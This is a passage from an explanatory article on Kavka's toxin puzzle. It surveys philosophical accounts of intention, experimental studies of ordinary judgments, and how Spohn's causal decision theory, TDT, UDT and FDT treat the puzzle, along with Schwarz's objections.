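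If Holton is right, it can be rational to stick with a plan even when the no-regret condition fails. Bratman could still treat meeting the condition as one good reason to persist. But then the toxin agent's failure to meet it would not show that she should abandon her intention. To show that, Bratman would need his earlier argument about rule-worship. That argument does not depend on regret, because on Wednesday she can plainly see that she would do better not to drink. It also allows Yuri to persist, since by doing so he can still regain the trust he has lost.

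### What prevents the intention

The linking principle is about which intentions a person can rationally form. Premise 3 of the argument against the agent is stronger, because it says that she cannot intend to do what she knows she will not do. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- **No reason, no intention.** A person cannot intend an act that she sees no reason to do and good reason not to do. This is Kavka's view.
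- **No expectation of trying, no intention.** A person cannot intend an act if she is convinced that she will not even try to do it. Mele takes this to be the real obstacle.
- **Possible but irrational.** A person may be able to have the intention, but cannot rationally form it if she expects that she should abandon it. The linking principle supports only this.

Mele tests Kavka's claim with unusual cases. In one, Fred arranges for the toxin to end up in his favourite afternoon tea and for himself to forget about it. Tonight he can intend to drink the toxin unintentionally tomorrow, while knowing that he will have no reason to drink it. Fred wins nothing, because the billionaire forbids forgetting. But Fred still intends an act that he sees no reason to do, so Kavka's claim cannot be true of all intentions.

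Fred's brother Ted breaks none of the rules. An evil genius makes sure Ted drinks any non-lethal toxin near him, unless the genius knows that Ted will drink it intentionally. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, and he would need a reason to do that. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted sees that he will be ill tomorrow whatever he decides. He has no reason to drink the toxin, but once he intends to drink it, he has no reason to drop the intention. So he decides to drink it, expects to do so intentionally, and wins the million.

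Mele infers that most people cannot form the intention to drink because they are convinced that they will not drink, rather than because they lack a reason to. Ted also lacks a reason to drink, but he does not have this conviction. Ordinary people have the conviction and lack the reason, which is why Kavka's explanation looks right.

Fernando Rudy-Hiller, in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, accepts that Ted refutes Kavka's claim but thinks Mele's explanation is incomplete. He distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an act, from motivating reasons, the motives that explain it. On his principle, a person cannot intend an act if she believes she will have no motive at the time that could explain her doing it intentionally. He finds such a motive in Ted's situation, since Ted intends to drink and has nothing to gain by revoking that intention. An ordinary person foresees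 no such motive, so she is convinced that she will not even try to drink the toxin.

This covers the case of a smoker who sees no good reason to smoke tomorrow but knows that she will. Her craving could explain her smoking, so she can intend to smoke. It also lets people form intentions for the sake of autonomous benefits. Someone torn between two options may choose one tonight just to stop thinking about it and get on with urgent work. The benefit comes from deciding, and she can form the intention because she can also see what would move her to carry it out.

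However, if Ted's intention can help to supply his motive, an ordinary agent's intention might do the same for her if it lasted until the afternoon. She does not expect it to last because, unlike Ted, she will have an excellent reason to give it up. In her case, then, Rudy-Hiller's explanation seems to depend on the same fact as Bratman's, that she could not expect to keep the intention. Rudy-Hiller doubts the linking principle and thinks Ted counts against it, because it may not be rational for Ted to carry out his rationally formed intention. But Bratman's wording of the principle covers only agents who expect to control whether they act. Ted will drink no matter what he intends, and he does not think he should abandon his intention.

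On all of these accounts, a reliable follower of CDT cannot form the intention, because she knows that nothing will move her to drink. But a convinced follower of Gauthier can form it and win the money if her commitment would move her to drink, even if Gauthier is wrong about what is rational.

### Experiments on ordinary judgments

Philosophers often appeal to what people would naturally say about such intentions. In *Toxic intentions*, Buckwalter and Turri (2024) tested what people say, using three experiments based on the toxin puzzle. Participants denied that a man had good reason to drink a toxic chemical, but still judged that he voluntarily intended to drink it. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that the ordinary concept of intention does not require a reason to act, and that people consider intentions as voluntary as decisions.

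Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, in *Impossible Intentions*, went further and asked whether a person can intend what she believes to be impossible. In their first experiment, 540 American adults each read one of five stories. In one story, a captured operative faces torture, and in half of the versions he believes it is impossible to withstand the torture but says that he will. Participants rated whether the character intended the act on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.25 when the character thought the act impossible and 6.32 when he or she thought it possible, both well above the midpoint of 4.

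Another experiment, with 290 participants in the final sample, used only the story of Sabrina, a physicist who says that she will solve a certain mathematical proof. The researchers varied both her belief and the answers on offer. A third experiment, with 140 participants, added that Sabrina cancels all her other work to concentrate on the proof. These are the shares who said that she intended to solve it:

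| Answers on offer | She thinks it impossible | She thinks it possible |
|---|---|---|
| "does intend" or "does not intend" | 94% | 100% |
| "actually does intend" or "is only telling herself she intends" | 46% | 92% |
| The same pair, after she cancels her other work | 82% | 96% |

The 46% is no different from chance. Many participants seem to have believed Sabrina until the answers gave them a way to doubt her, and then wanted to see her act on the intention.

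These results count against Kavka's claim as an account of the ordinary concept. They count much less against Mele's, because Sabrina tries despite expecting to fail, whereas the toxin agent expects not even to try to drink the toxin. Sabrina's cancelled work is also evidence that she means it, and the toxin agent has no comparable evidence. People may also be willing to call something an intention that Kavka's scanner would not detect. Buckwalter and colleagues say that their findings do not show whether impossible intentions are common or rational.

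### A decision tree that includes intending

van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, ask whether standard decision theory can represent the puzzle at all. They consider ideal agents, who can work out every consequence of every plan and never make mistakes. For such agents, an intention is usually just a plan, meaning a list of what to do at each point that the plan allows them to reach. But an ordinary decision tree shows only acts and chance events. It has no place for the moment when someone forms an intention, which is what the billionaire pays for.

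They therefore make forming the intention a move in the tree. The agent first chooses whether to intend to drink. If she doesn't, the story ends with no money and no illness, since they assume that nobody then offers her the toxin. If she does, she gets the million and reaches another choice, whether to drink. (Spohn, by contrast, puts a single decision behind both the scan and the act.) With the illness at $50,000, as before, she has three plans:

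| Plan | Worth | Does she plan to do what she plans to intend? | Highest payoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend, then drink | $950,000 | Yes | No |
| Intend, then do not drink | $1,000,000 | No | Yes |
| Do not intend | $0 | Yes, since she forms no intention | No |

van Hees and Roy propose two rules that conflict here. Under the payoff rule, she adopts the plan with the highest expected payoff. Under the consistency rule, if her plan includes forming an intention to do something, it must also include doing it. The payoff rule selects intending and then not drinking, which the consistency rule forbids. No plan in the tree satisfies both.

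Their Proposition 6.1 generalises the result. In any decision tree where an agent can form an intention to do something, and can later choose between doing it and doing something else, payoffs can be assigned so that she cannot obey both rules. This assumes that her intentions are compatible with one another and add up to a complete plan. The proof works by rewarding her for forming the intention and then doing the other thing, and giving her nothing otherwise. The clash can therefore arise wherever forming an intention is itself a choice and can have autonomous benefits, not only in the toxin puzzle.

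The proposition leaves open which rule to relax. If the agent takes the best plan that obeys the consistency rule, she will intend to drink and then drink, as McClennen and Gauthier recommend. Bratman's verdict therefore requires more than consistency between intending and acting. The linking principle adds that she must not expect it to be rational to abandon the intention when the time comes. Bratman thinks that when the afternoon comes, it will be rational to abandon the intention to drink. The principle therefore rules out "intend, then drink" and leaves her with the plan of neither intending nor drinking, which is worth $0.

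## Spohn, TDT and UDT: one decision behind both the scan and the act

The agent in van Hees and Roy's tree makes two choices, whether to intend to drink and whether to drink, and the most profitable plan is to intend to drink but then not drink. That plan is unavailable if a single decision settles both what the scanner reads and what she does the next day. She can then either drink and get the money or do neither. Spohn uses this idea to defend drinking within CDT. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) use a similar idea but replace CDT.

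### Spohn's early and late decisions

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn gives up his view, held since 1976, that it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists usually explain their smaller winnings by saying that the situation rewards irrationality, an excuse Spohn came to find self-pitying. He now thinks that CDT itself recommends the profitable choice if one gets the causal structure right, and that the toxin puzzle shows this more clearly than Newcomb's problem does.

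Spohn draws the puzzle as a graph in which points stand for variables and arrows for direct causal influence. An ordinary graph has four variables: whether the agent drinks the toxin, how she feels afterwards, what the scanner reads, and whether she gets the money. One arrow runs from drinking to how she feels, and another from the scanner's reading to the money. No arrow connects the two pairs, so drinking only makes her ill.

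This graph leaves out her intention, so Spohn adds a point for her decision. By "decision" he means the whole state of mind in which she settles on an act, including her beliefs and desires. If she decides only when the toxin is in front of her, the decision comes after the scan and affects only the drinking, so she should not drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the act. On the figures used so far, deciding to drink is then worth $950,000 and deciding not to is worth nothing, so CDT recommends deciding to drink. The offer requires a decision by midnight, and Spohn concludes that the graph with the early decision is the right one. The next day she drinks the toxin without reconsidering.

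If we remove the decision to get back to the four ordinary variables, drinking and the scanner's reading are still correlated. Spohn represents this with an arrow from drinking back in time to the reading. He calls it a "shadow arrow" because it means only that an earlier decision caused both, not that drinking caused the reading.

CDT's verdict depends on the direction of this arrow. Normally, when one removes a common cause, the new arrow runs from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the scan to the drinking. But a decision graph leaves out all arrows into an act, since the agent treats the act as hers to choose. The link between scan and act would therefore disappear, and CDT would again favor not drinking. Spohn instead stipulates that the arrow runs from the act to the decision's other effects, whatever their order in time. He argues that the timing of the scan is irrelevant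 to the causal structure. If the scanner took its reading after she drank, the arrow would stay in the graph, and the same decision would still cause both the reading and the drinking.

Spohn still counts himself a causal theorist because he gives weight to such a correlation only when the agent's own decision is the common cause. In his smoking example, if a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, a person with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. This comparison helps him less than it seems to, because people cannot usually drop a desire just because it is bad for them, and Kavka's complaint was that they cannot form an intention just because it is profitable.

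### Closing the question at midnight

Everyone can agree that an irrevocable decision to drink would be worth making. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines people who have evolved the ability to keep to their diets, and so carry out their resolutions with no chance of reconsidering. He says that under every decision theory, such people should resolve, before Newcomb's predictor acts, to take one box. If Kavka's agent had this ability, she would have just as good a reason to resolve to drink.

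Spohn's argument assumes something close to it. He holds that someone who has decided refuses to reconsider and does not even think that she might. He argues that anyone who expects to decide again about the same act admits that she has not yet decided. He allows that people change their minds. A woman may honestly promise to marry a man and, two weeks later, have good reasons not to. To an observer she has decided twice, but she could not have expected this when she made the promise.

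This explains why nobody can win by planning to change her mind, but it does not show that Kavka's agent can decide at all. She knows at midnight that by the afternoon she will have the money and an excellent reason to reconsider. If she expects to reconsider, by Spohn's definition she has not decided, and his graph with the late decision applies to her.

Commenters raised this problem in a 2023 LessWrong thread, *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*. One accepts that Spohn's graphs show how a follower of CDT could win, but finds no argument in his paper that people can commit themselves in this way. This commenter regards an earlier resolution as only a suggestion to one's later self, who still has to choose. Another replies with a few lines of code for a program that deliberates only if it has not already stored a decision for the situation. The first commenter answers that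 the question was about humans. A third commenter describes keeping to a plan to cover 100 miles by resting until fatigue had passed. That case is closer to Bratman's second beer than to the toxin, because a person who keeps going usually expects to be glad of it afterwards.

Wolfgang Schwarz makes a different objection in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He grants that ideally rational agents can bind themselves, but argues that an agent who had bound herself to take one box would carry out her plan automatically, without deciding anything. If the same is true of the toxin, Spohn has shown that it can be rational to turn oneself into someone who drinks. According to CDT, anyone who has a choice in the afternoon should still not drink the toxin.

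### The rules of TDT and UDT

A follower of TDT can leave the question open at midnight, reconsider it with the toxin in front of her, and still drink. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the rule in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009): "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The rule applies wherever the same computation runs, including in a predictor's simulation of the agent.

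Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone may know how both machines work without having done the multiplication. If she learns that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she can conclude that the one on Venus does too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky represents this by adding a node to the causal graph for the result of the calculation, with an arrow to each display. He also treats a decision as the result of a computation. To consider choosing differently, the agent supposes that the computation has a different result and works out how everything that depends on it would change.

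This resembles Spohn's graph, and a commenter in the 2023 thread quotes an earlier LessWrong post that credits Spohn with discovering TDT's algorithm first, as a variant of CDT. But the node Spohn adds is a state of mind that occurs at a particular time and has ordinary effects, while Yudkowsky's is a mathematical fact, which has no date. So under TDT it doesn't matter whether she deliberates before or after the scan, as long as the scanner's reading depends on the result of the same computation.

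Wei Dai proposed the theory now called UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also in 2009. He describes the agent as a program whose input is all its memories and observations. It should return whichever output has the best expected result across all the possible worlds it cares about. These include worlds that its observations seem to rule out, because what it would do on this input may still affect what happens in them.

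In Dai's example, counterfactual mugging, an agent starts with $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a predictor asks her for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, an agent who would pay averages 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, while one who would refuse ends up with $100. Under UDT, she should therefore pay even after seeing the coin land heads.

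Yudkowsky and Dai don't discuss the toxin puzzle in either post, so the verdicts below come from applying their two rules to it.

### A scanner that predicts the drinking

Suppose first that the scanner in effect predicts whether she will drink, and is right with probability q whichever she is going to do. The two simplest policies have these average values:

- Always drink: 1,000,000q − 50,000
- Never drink: 1,000,000(1 − q)

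Drinking is worth more when 2,000,000q > 1,050,000, so when q is above 0.525. The two accuracies of Wapner's lie detector must add up to more than 1.05, which gives the same threshold when they are equal. At an accuracy of 0.9, always drinking is worth $850,000 and never drinking $100,000. CDT does not allow this comparison in the afternoon, because the comparison lets the chance of payment vary with an act that has no effect on the payment.

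UDT can also recommend different acts for different observations. If the scanner predicts only what she would do after seeing the money arrive, her best policy is to drink if the money arrives and not drink if it doesn't. This policy is worth $950,000q on average, or $855,000 when the accuracy q is 0.9, and it beats never drinking once q is above about 0.513.

But Kavka's billionaire asks for an unconditional intention. Suppose the scanner rewards only people it predicts would drink whether or not the money came. Under UDT, the agent should then drink even if the scanner has made a mistake and her account is empty, because always drinking still has the highest average value. Gauthier's test would not require her to drink in that case.

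### After she has seen the money

With this kind of predictive scanner, the case works like Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker who has reached home is in the same position as the agent who has seen her balance. Yudkowsky lists the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves, which may seem surprising because followers of TDT, unlike followers of UDT, update on what they observe. One might therefore expect the agent to treat the million as settled and not drink the toxin.

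If the scanner is perfect, she still drinks. Her balance depends on the scanner's reading, and the reading depends on the result of her computation. When she considers what would happen if the result were "do not drink", she has to change everything that depends on it, including her balance. In Dai's bet, by contrast, the coin toss does not depend on her computation. An agent who updates on seeing heads holds that fact fixed, so she sees paying only as a loss of $100.

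Updating can affect the toxin case if the scanner sometimes reports the opposite of the truth. Suppose the agent is already convinced that she will not drink. When the money arrives, she infers that the scanner misread her. If she holds that error fixed, she will conclude that it would also have misread her if she were going to drink, so drinking would have cost her the million. She therefore leaves the toxin, as she expected. If she had started convinced that she would drink, she would have inferred that the scanner was working, and would have drunk. Yudkowsky's brief statement of TDT does not settle which conviction she should start with. A UDT agent avoids the difficulty because she evaluates her policy without updating on the payment.

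### A scanner that reads only the intention

Kavka's scanner, however, detects what she intends at midnight and does not predict what she will do. If she can intend to drink and then not drink, UDT treats the intention and the act as separate outputs, one based on what she knows at midnight and the other on what she knows the next afternoon. The payment depends only on the intention, so her best policy is to intend to drink and then leave the toxin, which earns her the full $1,000,000. In that case, neither TDT nor UDT recommends drinking.

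These theories recommend drinking the toxin only if something ties the intention to the act. Premise 3, that an agent cannot intend to do what she knows she will not do, provides such a tie if she knows herself well. What she can intend at midnight then depends on what she would do in the afternoon. In effect, she predicts her own act, and the scanner reads her prediction. The accuracy q therefore depends on both her self-knowledge and the quality of the scanner, which are excellent in Kavka's story. So these theories need an account of what people can intend before they can give a verdict.

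Yudkowsky's argument for TDT also may not cover the case. He restricts it to problems in which the payoff depends on the type of decision one makes, not on the exact algorithm that produces it. A commenter on his post described a game that seems to fall outside this class. Someone submits a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a TDT program, which assigns equal probability to its opponent running TDT or CDT. The TDT program cooperates, because cooperating yields 2.5 on average and defecting yields 1. A submitted CDT program then defects and scores 6, while a submitted TDT program cooperates and scores 5. Yudkowsky replied that the payoffs here depend on the algorithm itself.

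The toxin puzzle may also be outside the class. Two agents might be alike in that neither would drink the toxin, yet one might get a million dollars because she somehow managed to intend to drink it. The billionaire's payment would then depend on how an agent thinks as well as on what she would do.

One commenter in the 2023 thread thinks the puzzle is inconsistent, because the scanner can exist only if her later decision can already be determined at midnight, while the argument against drinking assumes that it can't. But a scanner can detect an intention that she will later abandon. And the argument against drinking requires that she can foresee her later decision, since she reasons at midnight from what she knows she will do.

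### Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT. A follower of FDT evaluates an option by asking what would happen if FDT recommended it. Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He notes that FDT closely resembles the theory in Gauthier's earlier book *Morals by Agreement*, which their paper did not mention.

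Schwarz's main example is a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He thinks she should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. A commenter objected that FDT would recommend paying if the blackmailer were fallible enough and the demand small enough. Schwarz accepted this but said FDT would still recommend refusing a highly reliable blackmailer. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

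Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better. Among agents who already have the million, those who don't drink the toxin are $50,000 better off than those who do. FDT does better only if we also count how likely each kind of agent is to get the million, and that depends on what whoever hands out the money chooses to reward. In the piece on binding, Schwarz describes a demon who puts a million dollars in a box for anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. These two-boxers leave with $1,001,000, and one-boxers leave with $1,000. A second billionaire could just as well reward people who would not drink Kavka's toxin.

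A commenter replied that situations like Newcomb's are common, because people constantly judge character to decide whom to trust, while vengeful demons are rare. This is a reasonable defence of being someone who keeps promises, but it gives less support to drinking the toxin, since offers to pay someone for intending to do something pointless are also rare.

Schwarz's more technical objection is that a follower of FDT has to suppose things that are mathematically false. If FDT in fact recommends drinking, the hypothesis that it recommends not drinking is false in the same way as the claim that 123 times 456 is 56,089. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the hypothesis would imply both that she got the money and that she did not. Yudkowsky and Soares treat how to reason from such hypotheses as the main open problem for their theory.

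Schwarz asks why they don't more simply suppose that one is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. Spohn's model also avoids the problem, because his agent's decision is an ordinary mental state that could have been different. The toxin case doesn't seem to need anything more elaborate, since the scanner examines the agent's own brain instead of a copy of her.

### Updatelessness and commitment

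Updateless reasoning is still disputed. In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, says that he does not regard UDT as the perfect decision theory but wants to persuade friends who don't see its appeal. A commenter on a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes recommends taking one box if both are full, but both if the large one is empty. The corresponding policy in the toxin case is to drink only if the money has arrived. As calculated above, that policy succeeds only if the scanner responds to what she would do once she had the money.

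*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a much harsher case. A woman must choose between two boxes and can see a live bomb in the left one. A predictor that errs only once in a trillion trillion cases put it there because it predicted that she would take the right one. She is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect. Under FDT, she should take the box with the bomb, because people who would do that almost never find a bomb there.

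The post proposes keeping such recommendations but no longer presenting them as conclusions about which choice is best. It attributes them to a separate consideration, something like "cooperating with your past self", which is close to McClennen's view of the toxin case. On this approach, the causal theorist's calculation for the afternoon can be correct but leave out a reason the agent may have to drink. But it is unclear why cooperating with her past self should require drinking, since at midnight she wanted the million dollars and would have preferred to get it without being ill.
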